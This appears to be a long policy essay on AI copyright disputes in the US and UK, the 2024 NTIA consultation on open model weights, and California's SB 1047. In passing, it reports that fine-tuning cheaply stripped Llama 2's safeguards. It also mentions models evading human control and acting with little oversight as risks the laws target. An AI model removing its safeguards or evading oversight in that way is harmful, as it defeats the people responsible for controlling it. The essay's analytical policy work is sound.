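The US Copyright Office, which registers works and advises Congress, opened an inquiry into copyright and AI in August 2023. Its *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025) counts more than 10,000 comments from 67 countries. About half dealt with copyright in works made with AI, according to Sidley's *U.S. Copyright Office Issues Report on Artificial Intelligence and Copyrightability*. Signatories of the letter to Congress took part, and in *Artists Using Generative AI* they described AI as an aid to their craft, not something that produces art automatically.

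In January 2025 the U.S. Copyright Office answered that copyright protects AI output only where a person determined enough of the expression (*Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report*, 2025). If the singer writes a melody and has the program orchestrate it, she keeps her rights in the melody, which listeners can still hear. She can also protect her changes to the result and the way she arranges it. But if she types "slow, sad strings" and accepts what comes out, she owns no copyright in it. The Office wrote that with current technology "prompts alone do not provide sufficient human control" (quoted in IPWatchdog's *Part Two*, 2025).

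The artists' comments probably changed little, because the Copyright Office had already applied this approach to *Zarya of the Dawn*, a comic book with AI-generated pictures. It protected the author's text and arrangement but not the images (Mills, 2026, *Supreme Court Lets Stand Ruling That Bars AI Copyright*). It had also issued guidance in March 2023, five months before the inquiry. On 2 March 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal by Stephen Thaler, who wanted copyright for a picture with a machine as its author.

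Artists who use AI kept copyright protection for their own contribution, which many had feared losing. Opponents of AI also benefited, perhaps more, because a studio that replaces its writers with a chatbot gets a script that anyone may copy, and so has a financial reason to keep people involved.

The Copyright Office leaned towards AI's opponents on the question of training. In a draft report of May 2025, it concluded that some commercial training goes beyond fair use, especially when developers obtain works illegally and the output competes with the originals. President Trump dismissed the Office's head, Shira Perlmutter, the day after its release. She sued, and the Supreme Court has let her stay in office while the case continues, according to Law360's *Trump Loses Bid To Remove Copyright Office Leader For Now*.

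The report does not bind courts, and most decisions on training come from lawsuits. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries, although the judge had ruled that training on books it had bought was fair use. Guo (2026) reports in *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from October 2026* that authors and artists were still filing new suits that month.

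### The British consultation

In December 2024 the British government asked for views on four policies. It could leave copyright law alone, require licences for all AI training, allow all data mining, or allow data mining unless the rights holder opted out. It said it preferred the last option.

Musicians and authors campaigned hard against it. Record companies backed a campaign called Make It Fair, and Elton John and Paul McCartney criticized the government in public. The consultation drew 11,520 responses, and about 80 officials read them without using AI. UK government's *Copyright and artificial intelligence statement of progress* (2025) gives the preferences of the roughly 10,100 people and organizations that replied through the online survey:

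| Policy | Share of online replies |
|---|---|
| Require licences in all cases | 88% |
| Change nothing | 7% |
| Allow data mining with an opt-out | 3% |
| Allow all data mining | 0.5% |
| No preference given | 1.5% |

These numbers measure organization better than public opinion. More than 3,000 responses followed templates that interested groups had written. Most technology firms preferred one of the two exceptions, but far fewer of them responded. The government also warned that replies from AI users might not represent all the sectors that use AI. For example, a hairdresser who writes advertisements with a chatbot had as much at stake as many respondents, but had no association to send her a template.

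The House of Lords repeatedly backed an amendment by Beeban Kidron, a film director and peer, that would have made AI developers disclose which copyrighted works they used. The government resisted, and in June 2025 the two Houses compromised on a report and an economic assessment, both due by 18 March 2026.

In the UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), ministers dropped their preference for a copyright exception with an opt-out and named no replacement. Opposition from creators was the main reason, but some AI developers disliked the plan too, because they expected so many people to opt out that the exception would be useless. The law firm Slaughter and May notes that ministers had already conceded that stating a preference was a mistake.

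Creators stopped a change to the law but did not get the disclosure duty. Ministers also rejected some rights holders' request to apply British copyright law to models trained abroad. Ministers feared developers would withdraw models from Britain, which would hurt the start-ups that build on them and the businesses that use them. Downstream users thus influenced the outcome mostly because ministers expected a withdrawal to harm them.

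The government agreed with most respondents that Britain should abolish its 1988 protection for works without a human author but keep copyright in AI-assisted works, which is close to the American position. It also promised a consultation on digital replicas for the summer of 2026. In October, Caroline Dinenage, chair of the House of Commons culture committee, was still asking when the consultation would start and which minister was now responsible (House of Commons, *AI and copyright*, 2026).

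On 30 November Ian McKellen, Kate Winslet and other actors signed an Equity letter asking for "personality rights", which would let people object to unauthorized replicas of their appearance, voice or movements. Equity said that more than 5,000 members had signed, according to Inquisitr's *Ian McKellen and Kate Winslet sign letter seeking AI replica rights* (2026). Getty Images asked the Court of Appeal in November to hold Stability AI liable for copyright infringement, according to Pinsent Masons. It had lost that argument in the High Court, which found that Stability's model contained no copies of Getty's pictures.

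### Whether a small developer can list its training data

Over 90% of those who answered the British question on disclosure wanted developers to reveal their sources. The Startup Coalition, which represents young British technology firms, warned that software could not accurately identify every copyrighted work, that staff would have to check by hand, and that new firms would leave the market. Hugging Face, which hosts open models and datasets, replied that in its experience documentation is not an undue burden with the right tools, and that well-documented datasets are the most downloaded.

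The two organizations described different duties. Hugging Face's users describe a dataset as a whole, while some creators wanted a list of individual works. LAION's largest image collection has 5.85 billion entries, and checking one every second would take about 185 years.

Existing laws require only the simpler kind of disclosure. The EU's template for the training summary, which open developers must also publish, covers the types and amounts of data, the main public datasets, and the web crawlers used. Small firms may list fewer of the websites they copied from. California's law on training data, in force since January 2026, requires a summary of the datasets, their sources and whether they contain copyrighted material. It has no exemption for small or open developers, and it also covers anyone whose fine-tuning materially changes a system offered to the public. The firm that fine-tunes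 a chatbot for furniture shops might therefore have to publish a page about its customer conversations, though EU rules do not require this.

Writing a public summary of training data takes little work, but publishing it may invite a lawsuit. MosaicML had announced which datasets it used, including a collection that contained pirated books, and the authors who sued it relied on that announcement. Rivals that did not disclose their datasets gave authors less evidence. Requiring every company to publish a summary would remove this advantage of secrecy, but only if regulators enforce the rule. Before the EU could fine anyone, Mishcon de Reya noted reports that many companies had not published the summary it requires.

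In Britain, more than 10,000 people signed Phelan's petition, *Protect creators' rights*, which called for a statutory duty to identify individual works. Ministers replied on 27 August 2026 that they were still considering what role transparency could play.

### Where creators' demands touched safety

Nearly all these demands concerned copyright, consent or pay. None would have required developers to test models for dangerous abilities or report incidents. Anthropic claimed in the British consultation that allowing all data mining would "improve AI safety". Broader data may reduce some biases, but copyright law does not stop developers from testing their models before release.

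Labels have more to do with safety, because they can expose deepfakes. Most respondents in Britain supported labels for wholly AI-generated content, but creators who use AI wanted exceptions. The Association of Photographers asked for no labels on photographs taken by people and edited with AI tools, and Pact wanted labels only where there was a tangible risk of harm. The EU has relaxed its rule for evidently artistic or fictional works, which does little harm to safety because few viewers mistake a film for news. Exempting every AI-edited photograph would be riskier, because the exemption would cover a real picture of a demonstration to which someone had added a politician.

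Actors have linked voice cloning to fraud. The "Save Our Voices Now" campaign of August 2026 cited a figure that voice scams had targeted 28% of British adults, according to the OECD's *UK Celebrities Launch Campaign Against AI Voice Cloning Amid Rising Scams* (2026). A legal right to one's voice would help an actor sue an advertiser, but it would do less against a scammer abroad, who is already breaking the law and is hard to find.

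Disclosure of training data has prevented some harm, mostly where developers disclosed more than a summary. Stanford researchers could check LAION's dataset because it was public, and in December 2023 they found that it contained links to images of child sexual abuse. LAION withdrew the dataset and released a cleaned version the next year.

SAG-AFTRA supported SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on catastrophic harm from AI. Musicians' groups helped defeat a 2025 Senate proposal that threatened state AI laws, including Tennessee's protection for voices.

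## Open model weights and public comments in Washington, 2023 to 2026

Artists who use AI sent comments to the Copyright Office in 2023 and probably changed little. A few months later the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that advises the president on internet policy, asked the public whether the government should restrict open-weight models. This question mattered more to programmers and start-ups. NTIA received only 332 comments. In July 2024 it advised against restrictions for the time being, as GitHub and other open-source groups had hoped, but it is hard to show that their comments were the reason.

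### What changes when a developer publishes the weights

The Open Source Initiative thought acceptable-use policies were pointless for open models because a developer cannot cut off people who have downloaded its model. The developer also cannot repair a faulty safeguard in their copies. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) lists the inability to withdraw a published model as one of five differences between open and closed models. The other four are that more people can get open models, users can alter them more, users can run them on their own computers, and developers cannot see how they are used. Limits on who may download a model offer little protection. Meta restricted access to its first LLaMA model, but the weights leaked online in March 2023.

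According to NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), removing the safeguards from one version of Meta's Llama 2 by fine-tuning cost less than $200 and left its other abilities intact. People also bypass the safeguards of closed models, but the companies running those models can filter what users send and adjust their defences.

The same differences explain why small firms and researchers want open weights. A clinic can use an open model without sending its patients' records to another company. A programmer can improve the model in a language that its developer neglected. A researcher can repeat an experiment on exactly the same model years later, whereas companies regularly retire closed models, as happened with GPT-4o. A start-up need not worry that its supplier will cut off access once the two begin to compete. Kapoor and colleagues caution that open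 developers usually lack the user feedback that helps companies improve closed models, and that some research also requires the training data.

### Marginal risk

Much of the American debate has been about marginal risk, the danger that an open model adds beyond that of closed models and older tools such as search engines. Suppose fraudsters trick 100 of a furniture shop's customers every month with emails written by hand or with a closed chatbot. If a laboratory then publishes an open model and the number rises to 104, the model's marginal risk is four victims a month.

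*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists the six steps that Kapoor and colleagues propose for assessing it. In the shop's case, analysts would:

1. define the threat, such as personalized emails that ask for card details
2. estimate how much of this fraud happens without open models
3. check which defences exist, such as spam filters
4. look for evidence that the open model increases the fraud
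5. work out how hard it would be to defend against the increase
6. state their assumptions and what they do not know

Kapoor and colleagues reviewed research on seven kinds of misuse and found that most of it did not clearly assess marginal risk.

The comparison is fair to open developers, since it makes little sense to restrict a model for providing information that any search engine finds. But it can mislead when developers release one model after another. If each of ten releases raises the number of victims by 4% over the one before, the shop's victims rise from 100 to 148 a month, although no single release looked dangerous. The framework also doesn't settle what to do when good evidence is missing. People who agree that a model's marginal risk is unknown can still disagree about whether its developer must show that it is safe or the government must show that it is dangerous. The choice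 matters a great deal for open weights because the developer cannot recall them after a mistake.

### The 2024 consultation

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI told the Commerce Department to consult the public and report on "dual-use foundation models" whose weights are widely available. The order defined dual-use foundation models as those with at least tens of billions of parameters that excel at dangerous tasks or could easily be modified to do so. Its examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make biological and other weapons, automating cyberattacks, and evading human control.

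NTIA (2024) published its request for comments on 26 February 2024 and allowed 30 days for replies. It asked about the benefits and risks of open weights compared with closed models, their effect on competition and national security, and the government's role. NTIA counted 332 written comments, while the Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA’s AI Open Model Weights RFC* gives the number as 362. Commenters included companies that publish their models, such as Meta and Stability AI, and companies that mostly do not, such as OpenAI. GitHub, Hugging Face and EleutherAI, which had all campaigned for the EU's open-source exemption, commented as well. So did the American Civil Liberties Union, biosecurity researchers at Johns Hopkins University, and Engine, which represents start-ups.

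NTIA published its report on 30 July. It counted a risk as marginal only if the harm was greater than with closed models, with smaller models or other technology, and with the open models already in circulation. The last condition reflects the fact that no restriction can recall weights that people have already downloaded.

Few risks clearly passed this test. NTIA found that no existing model, open or closed, gave more help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons than the internet did, though that finding described the models of mid-2024 and is weak evidence about later ones. The clearest exception was fake sexual images of children and of real people who had not consented. NTIA concluded that open models added to this danger because they let people produce so many images so quickly. But people make these images with small models such as Stable Diffusion 1.5, which has 860 million parameters,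 far below the size in the order's definition. A restriction on the largest models would therefore have missed the best-documented harm.

NTIA considered restricting weights, monitoring the risks and promoting openness. It chose monitoring because it found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. The government would collect evidence, compare it with thresholds and act when a risk crossed one, if necessary by restricting weights. An appendix gives the example of a model that someone with a specialized master's degree could use to build a weapon from materials that specialist suppliers sell without legal restrictions. In that case, the government should consider restricting either that class of models or the materials.

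The plan depends on noticing a danger before someone publishes the weights. NTIA recommended testing closed models, since open models tend to acquire the same abilities later, and called the time in between the "policymaking runway". Commenters disagreed about its length. The Center for AI Policy put it at about a year and a half, and the company Unlearn.AI at six months to a year. Stability AI thought it had shrunk from 28 months to about eight, while Meta said nobody could give a general estimate. Withers (2024), in *Response to NTIA Request for Comment*, suggested that rising costs and secrecy might lengthen it. NTIA admitted that evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might appear only after a release, and that the government could not yet monitor many of the risks.

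### Whose arguments NTIA took up

NTIA built its analysis on marginal risk and cited 17 commenters in support of that approach. They included GitHub, Mozilla, Meta, Microsoft, the US Chamber of Commerce and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. The 17 opinions were not all independent. The paper by Kapoor and colleagues, which NTIA quoted for its definition of marginal risk, had 25 authors, including people who worked at GitHub, Meta, Mozilla AI and the Center for Democracy and Technology. All four organizations or their parent bodies were among the 17 commenters. Another author was Alex Engler, whose 2022 post helped start the argument over open source in Brussels. The authors wrote in a personal capacity, but the idea had supporters inside several of the organizations that recommended it.

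NTIA had also asked for a comparison with closed models before anyone commented. The commenters can therefore take credit for supplying the research and for broad agreement on the method, but probably not for the idea of the comparison.

The report discusses the interests of small firms throughout. NTIA accepted that open weights spare start-ups the cost of training a model and help them compete with established companies, citing Engine, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the research organization RAND. Mozilla argued that customers who build on one company's API may find it expensive to switch. Large companies made similar arguments, and NTIA noted that they might have their own reasons, since a company can publish a model to make its own technology the standard, and a market with many open models can look competitive while a few companies control the chips.

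Databricks, a data and AI company, wanted the government to allow open weights "even at the frontier level", but NTIA kept the option of restricting them. NTIA's final advice was closest to that of the Johns Hopkins center, which opposed immediate export controls but wanted the government to prepare them. The center had described how, less than a month after the release of Evo, an open model that works with DNA and proteins, someone fine-tuned it on the protein shells of a class of viruses that infect humans.

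In its comment, OpenAI said it and Microsoft had stopped state-backed hackers from using its models, which it could not have done if the hackers had held the weights. NTIA reported this but noted that the hackers had chosen closed models even though open ones were available.

Two of the 17 welcomed the outcome the same day. Public Knowledge, a consumer group, stressed the finding that there was not enough evidence for restrictions. The Open Technology Institute, in New America's *NTIA’s Report Rightly Recognizes Open Foundation Models’ Importance to America’s Economy* (2024), praised the report's broad approach. The report did not create or remove any legal duty, but it gave a federal agency's backing to arguments that open-source developers were also using against a California safety bill that summer. It also went further on safety than many companies wanted, because it recommended audits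 and disclosure for both open and closed models, required by law where appropriate.

### From monitoring to promotion

President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025. The order had also required developers of the most powerful models to report safety test results to the government. Losing that requirement weakened federal safety provisions more than anything in NTIA's advice on weights did.

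In July 2025 the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, which shifted federal policy from tolerating open models to promoting them. The plan left the decision to publish weights to each developer and asked NTIA to help small and medium-sized businesses adopt open models. Like Engine, it argued that start-ups can build on these models without depending on a closed supplier. It also argued that American models could become the world's standard, a benefit NTIA had listed in 2024. The plan kept some of the monitoring by telling the Commerce Department to evaluate powerful AI systems for national security risks.

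The plan also called for evaluating Chinese models for censorship and propaganda. In 2024 NTIA had worried mainly that China would use American weights, but by 2025 some legislators were more concerned about Americans using Chinese ones. In January 2025 Senator Josh Hawley proposed banning imports of AI technology developed in China. The ban's wording could cover a start-up that downloads a Chinese open-weight model and runs it on its own computers. The No Adversarial AI Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in June, was narrower. It would keep Chinese AI out of federal agencies, so it would affect a start-up only if the start-up sold to the government. For small firms, this dispute differs from the one in 2024 because the restrictions would apply to a model's users, regardless of what its developer did.

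### What comments achieve

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires federal agencies to consider public comments before they issue most binding rules. A request for information like NTIA's comes earlier, when there is no proposed text to change, so it is harder to tell what the comments achieved.

Tran and colleagues assembled comments from 40 AI-related dockets (the public files of a rule or request) that had led to some response from the government. They began with 13,698 comments from files at ten agencies and kept 2,664. They excluded 10,452 comments, 8,327 of them from individuals, for being under two pages long, because earlier work had found little substance in such short comments. They also removed copies from mass campaigns. In one near-identical pair, an animator and the owner of a small business that serves the entertainment industry both accused OpenAI and Google of demanding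 "special carve outs in copyright law".

The researchers then counted the sources that each comment cited. A business comment of typical length cited about four. The table compares other commenters with businesses, at equal comment length:

| Commenter | All sources | Research articles | Legal sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Businesses | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Universities | 2.4 | 8.2 | 1.2* |
| Civil society groups | 2.3 | 3.4 | 2.2 |
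| Government bodies | 2.2 | 5.6 | 2.8* |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.7 | 1.1* | 3.3 |
| Individuals | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

*Not clearly different from businesses.

These results count against the theory that companies might capture AI regulation by overwhelming officials with technical evidence. Businesses mostly cited websites. Trade associations cited far more law, which suggests that companies leave the legal argument to them. A small firm that belongs to no association therefore lacks the kind of legal argument that officials see from its larger competitors' representatives. Citations to commenters' own work were also concentrated, with 38 commenters from civil society, business, universities and trade associations accounting for 55% of them.

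Citations are only one kind of evidence, however. A shop owner who writes half a page about how an AI supplier's new contract affected her prices may have nothing to cite, yet she knows something officials do not. Excluding short comments makes sense in a study of citations, but it leaves out most of the ordinary users who took part.

Other research suggests that such users rarely change a rule through numbers alone. Tran and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Steven Balla and others that found mass comment campaigns had little measurable influence on final rules. Respondents to a survey of 115 former Environmental Protection Agency officials valued data and technical recommendations. Work by Susan Webb Yackee and colleagues, however, found that agencies respond to the number of comments as well as their content, and that businesses have more influence than others.

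An agency's citation of a comment does not prove that the comment mattered. In a 2026 study of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, Alexander Love found that in roughly two-thirds of the cases where an agency cited a comment, it made no accompanying change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments that they rejected, especially from well-resourced groups, which Love attributes to their wanting a record that will stand up in court. NTIA had less reason to build such a record because it was giving advice, not issuing a rule, but the many commenters named in its notes are still poor evidence of who persuaded it.

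Tran and colleagues could not test whether comments influenced regulation, because many of the requests they studied have not yet led to one. They also did not examine whether commenters were supporting or attacking the sources they cited. Even a study that matched every request to its final rule would miss influence outside the written comments. Companies also lobby, testify to Congress and speak to the press, and NTIA held two public events and met interested groups while writing its report. A start-up founder may have changed an official's mind at one of those events or meetings without filing a comment.

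## The fight over California's SB 1047 in 2024

NTIA could only give advice about open models. In the spring of 2024, while it was reading the comments it had received, California's legislature was considering SB 1047, which would have put binding duties on the companies that train the largest models. State Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco had introduced the bill in February. It would have required nothing of most firms that build on other people's models, yet much of the loudest opposition came from founders and investors who spoke for such firms. Wiener amended the bill heavily over the summer, partly in response to them and partly to the AI company Anthropic, but Governor Newsom vetoed it in September.

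### What the bill required, and of whom

The version that passed, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), applied to "covered models". A model counted if its developer trained it with more than 10^26 operations and the computing power cost more than $100 million at market prices. In June the staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) estimated that the most advanced models of the time had used about a tenth as many operations. The bill was about what it called critical harms:

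- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- harm on the same scale from a model that acts with little human oversight and does something that would be a crime if a person did it
- other harms of comparable severity

Before training such a model, the developer would have had to protect it against theft and misuse, make sure it could shut the model down, and write a safety and security protocol explaining how it would test for critical harms. Before release, the developer would have had to assess the model and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. The bill would have prohibited release if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. From 2026, it would also have required the developer to hire an outside auditor every year. The developer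 would have had to publish the protocol and the audit report, with sensitive parts redacted, and report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours.

The attorney general could sue a developer that broke these rules. If the violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and 30% for later violations. For a model at the $100 million threshold, the maximums would be $10 million and $30 million. Courts could also award damages or order the developer to stop.

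The bill placed no duties on firms that merely bought access to a covered model, and it barred developers from using contracts to shift their liability under the bill onto customers in return for access. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance had feared that large model makers would do something very similar in Europe. The bill also provided for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for research, if the legislature funded it.

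### Seven disputed clauses

The Assembly committee rewrote much of the bill in June, and Wiener amended it again on 15 August. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's three co-sponsors, explained the August changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* (2024). The table tracks changes to the clauses that affected, or seemed to affect, people who build on models.

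| Clause | Objection | Wiener's answer | Text after June | Text after 15 August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | Nobody can switch off copies that others have downloaded | The duty ends when the model leaves the developer's possession | Covers modified copies only if the developer controls them | Covers the original model, too, only if the developer controls it |
| Modified copies | Developers would answer for what strangers do with their models | Open developers would not answer for heavily fine-tuned versions | Developer answers for copies fine-tuned below a fixed threshold | Developer's model must have caused or "materially enabled" the harm |
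| Fine-tuning threshold | Start-ups could become developers themselves | Only very expensive models are covered | 3 × 10^25 operations | 3 × 10^25 operations and more than $10 million |
| Perjury | Founders could go to prison over a wrong forecast | Perjury means deliberate lying | Kept | Removed |
| Frontier Model Division, a new regulator | One office could set the standards alone | Open to dropping it | Supervised by a five-member board; may change the thresholds | Abolished; an existing agency takes over its main powers |
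| "Reasonable assurance" of safety | Nobody knows what it means | Standards are still developing, and waiting for them would mean never legislating | Kept, defined as less than certainty | Replaced by "reasonable care" |
| Uniform prices for models and computing | Unrelated to safety and may distort markets | Gives start-ups the same terms as large firms | Kept | Removed |

The shutdown clause alarmed open-source developers the most. The version that the Senate Judiciary Committee (2024) examined in April required a developer to be able to stop a model, "including all copies and derivative models, on all computers and storage devices". No one can do that to a model that thousands of people have downloaded. A group of start-ups led by Y Combinator, an investor in very young companies, called the clause a "de facto ban on open-source AI development", according to ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups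 lock horns over California AI legislation*.

Wiener had promised by early June that the duty would not apply to open models, as Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* (2024) reported. The committee's amendment of 18 June mostly kept that promise. But on 2 August the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) pointed out that the new wording limited the duty to copies "controlled by a developer" but listed the covered model itself without that limit. In his *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), Wiener insisted on 11 August that the bill was already clear, but the final text added the missing limit.

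Andreessen Horowitz also warned that if the attorney general got a court to shut down a closed model, every start-up that had built a product on it could lose access at once. The August amendments removed shutdown and deletion as remedies, though a court could still order a developer to stop. The final bill also required developers to consider whether a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure. That might have helped a hospital, but not a business such as a furniture shop, which would have had to find another supplier for its bot.

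The perjury clause was less threatening than its opponents claimed. Y Combinator's letter warned that developers could go "to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software", a claim that Wiener disputed, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill*. The clause punished lying in a certificate signed by the chief technology officer, or someone more senior, of a company that had trained a covered model. Chris Lengerich, founder of the start-up Context Fund, had a better argument. He told Bloomberg Law that perjury makes sense for statements about the past, but that a certificate about the future risks of a general-purpose technology depends on how a judge and jury will read it ten years later. From April until June, the bill also called for some of these certificates before training, when the model did not yet exist. The committee removed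 that step. In August, Wiener removed the perjury clause and left false statements to the existing law on documents submitted to public agencies.

The criticism of "reasonable assurance" was also fair. The June text said only that the term "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty", without stating how much certainty was enough. The final bill used reasonable care, the usual standard in American negligence law, which courts have long experience applying. It also listed factors for them to consider, such as the quality of the developer's protocol and how it compared with those of similar companies.

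### What it would take for a start-up to become a developer

A start-up that fine-tunes an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters on 10 million tokens of insurance letters would use about 4.2 × 10^18 operations, at roughly six operations per parameter for each token. The bill's fine-tuning threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations is about seven million times higher. To reach it, the start-up would have to train on about 71 trillion tokens, more than five times the 13 trillion that OpenAI reportedly used to train GPT-4.

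The start-up's spending is just as far below the limit. The bill's two figures for a new model, 10^26 operations and $100 million, are equivalent at a price of one dollar per 10^18 operations. At that price the start-up's training run costs about four dollars, although a real run would cost more because rented chips never work at full efficiency. A run at the fine-tuning threshold would cost $30 million, so the $10 million floor that Wiener added in August made no difference at that price. It would have mattered if the price fell by more than two-thirds or if the state lowered the number of operations. The state could do that from 2027, but it could not lower the dollar figure.

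An earlier version of the bill, in April, also covered any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well on common benchmarks as one trained with 10^26 operations. Small models tend to catch up with older large ones, so this clause would in time have reached start-ups that trained cheap but capable models. By June Wiener had replaced it with the $100 million condition. Of all the changes to the bill, this one probably helped small firms that train their own models the most. It also weakened the bill's safety protections, because a cheap model that could help someone build a weapon would no longer be covered.

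Until June the bill also used a relative test for fine-tuning, which counted the result as a new model if the fine-tuning used more than 25% of the original model's training compute. The European Commission adopted a similar one-third rule a year later. The fixed compute threshold that replaced the 25% test could be applied even if the original developer kept its training compute secret. The August amendments settled a related worry about open models that several people had already fine-tuned, by counting only the fine-tuning that each person did themselves.

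Andreessen Horowitz argued in August that the thresholds would still catch start-ups, but it misread parts of the bill. The firm counted three existing models trained with more than 3 × 10^25 operations, but that threshold applied only to fine-tuning a model that was already covered. It also wrote that the law would cover anyone who modified a covered model "in any way", although the June text placed the duties on whoever did the original training or a very large fine-tuning run. The firm was right that the fine-tuning threshold had no dollar floor at the time, so Wiener's claim that the bill reached only models costing over $100 million was slightly too simple. It also said that several start-ups it had funded had raised well over $100 million to pay for training. Such a company might have been covered if it spent that much on a single model, but few people would think of it as a small business.

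The committee's staff, by contrast, thought the fine-tuning threshold was far too high to track danger. OpenAI told customers that a model's behaviour begins to change after 50 to 100 training examples, or about 200,000 tokens if each example is long. That is one part in 65 million of GPT-4's reported training text. The insurance start-up would use fifty times that many tokens and still be seven million times below the threshold. A change in behaviour need not be dangerous, but the Llama 2 example in NTIA's report had shown how cheaply fine-tuning can remove safeguards.

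Because altering a model costs little, the threshold determines who is responsible for the changes. Below it, the person who fine-tunes has no duties under the bill, and the original developer must take reasonable care that such changes do not make the model catastrophically dangerous. The committee's staff doubted that developers could do this for such a wide range of changes. A company that sells access can at least refuse a suspicious fine-tuning job, but one that publishes its weights has to rely on tests before release. The rule that spared the insurance start-up therefore burdened Meta, which publishes the kind of model the start-up needs.

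The August amendment may have accidentally opened a gap. Read literally, the final definition of a "covered model derivative" included fine-tuned copies only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, which left out the cheap changes that worried the committee. The drafters probably did not intend this, since Calvin described the amendment as relief for people who fine-tune. The developer's own testing still had to account for others fine-tuning the model or removing its safeguards.

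### Who opposed the bill in the name of small firms

Associations that represent large technology companies had opposed the bill from the start. In April, the Senate committee listed nine registered opponents, including TechNet, the California Chamber of Commerce and Chamber of Progress. By June there were 19. The newcomers included the National Federation of Independent Business, the Coalition of Small and Disabled Veteran Businesses, the California Fuels and Convenience Alliance and the California Land Title Association. The members of these groups were very unlikely to spend $100 million on training a model, so their stake was in the price and quality of the AI products they would buy. Some of the groups may simply have joined the coalition of trade associations that the Chamber of Commerce wrote for.

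Start-up founders did not join in large numbers until May and June. Lengerich said he and others had talked to Wiener's office early on and went public because they were dissatisfied with his changes. Y Combinator then organized its letter. The Markup counted more than 130 founders among the signatories, and ITPro counted over 140 companies, in fields such as health care and finance. Most of these companies presumably use models that others have trained. The signatories objected to liability for other people's misuse, thresholds that would soon be out of date, the shutdown clause and vague language. By the end of August, Wiener had changed the bill on all four points.

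Other campaigns ran at the same time. The AI Alliance, which includes Meta, IBM and many start-ups, published an open letter saying that the bill would penalize companies for opening up their models. Andreessen Horowitz set up a website against the bill. From the New World, a newsletter that opposed it, listed all three campaigns as one broad coalition. Other organizations and individuals objected in the R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047* that developers would have to "guarantee" that nobody could misuse their models. The bill never required a guarantee, and the clause they cited, which exempted models that developers could show to be harmless, was removed in June.

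The opponents sometimes contradicted each other. In April, the trade associations complained that the bill covered "any fine-tuning by downstream customers and users", while Chamber of Progress complained that it treated models built on existing ones too leniently, which would favour the large companies that owned the originals. Both complaints appear in the Senate committee's analysis.

Engine (2024), from the start-up group that had also written to NTIA, acknowledged Wiener's point that the bill would cover only a handful of developers if it were in force that day. But the group worried that steep penalties could discourage companies from publishing models, which would hurt start-ups even if the bill never placed a duty on them. It repeated its argument that start-ups depend on open models and added that they get better prices when many companies compete to make models. Engine supported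 CalCompute but wanted the state to create it through a separate bill.

Whether that would have happened depended mostly on Meta. In June Meta wrote to Wiener that the bill would discourage the release of models like Llama. This threat is hard to judge, since a company would have reason to make it even if it didn't mean it. The final bill gave Meta a fair amount of protection by excluding harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, and harm that the model had not materially enabled. These exclusions come close to NTIA's idea of marginal risk. But Meta would still have had to show that its largest models were safe even without their safeguards, which would have been easier for a closed competitor.

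Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of Databricks, predicted that if the bill passed, open models from abroad, probably from China, would overtake American ones within a year. The bill did not become law, but Chinese developers make the best open-weight models today. This suggests that California regulation did not decide which country leads in open models, though it does not prove that the bill would have been harmless.

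Academic researchers also depend on open models. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford called the bill "troubling" and worried that it would concentrate the technology in a few large companies. Bloomberg Law noted that the institute she co-directs receives some funding from Google and IBM. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies today's models, supported the bill.

The fight fits the Princeton chapter's idea of "judo politics" quite well, because opponents of a bill aimed at a few rich companies talked mostly about small ones. A few small firms might have paid under the April version of the bill. Under the version at the end of August, hardly any would have, except indirectly, in the way Engine described.

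### Who supported it

Small firms were among the bill's supporters too. In June the Assembly committee listed 39 supporters, including the three co-sponsors: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action, and Encode Justice, a youth organization that campaigns on AI. Many were research groups with a professional interest in catastrophic risk, such as Redwood Research. Others were young companies, including Elicit, which makes a research assistant, Depict.ai and General Agents. The Service Employees International Union in California was on the list, and an ironworkers' council had been listed in April. SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, also supported the bill. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, offered to support it if it was amended further.

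Economic Security California Action was the only co-sponsor whose main argument concerned competition. It argued that Amazon, Google and Microsoft controlled the computing power and large models that start-ups need, and could give better terms to companies they owned or favoured. The bill's uniform pricing clause addressed this concern. It would have required developers of covered models and operators of large computing clusters to publish one price list for everyone, and barred them from discriminating unlawfully between customers. Start-ups that build on other companies' models had more to gain from this clause than from anything else in the bill.

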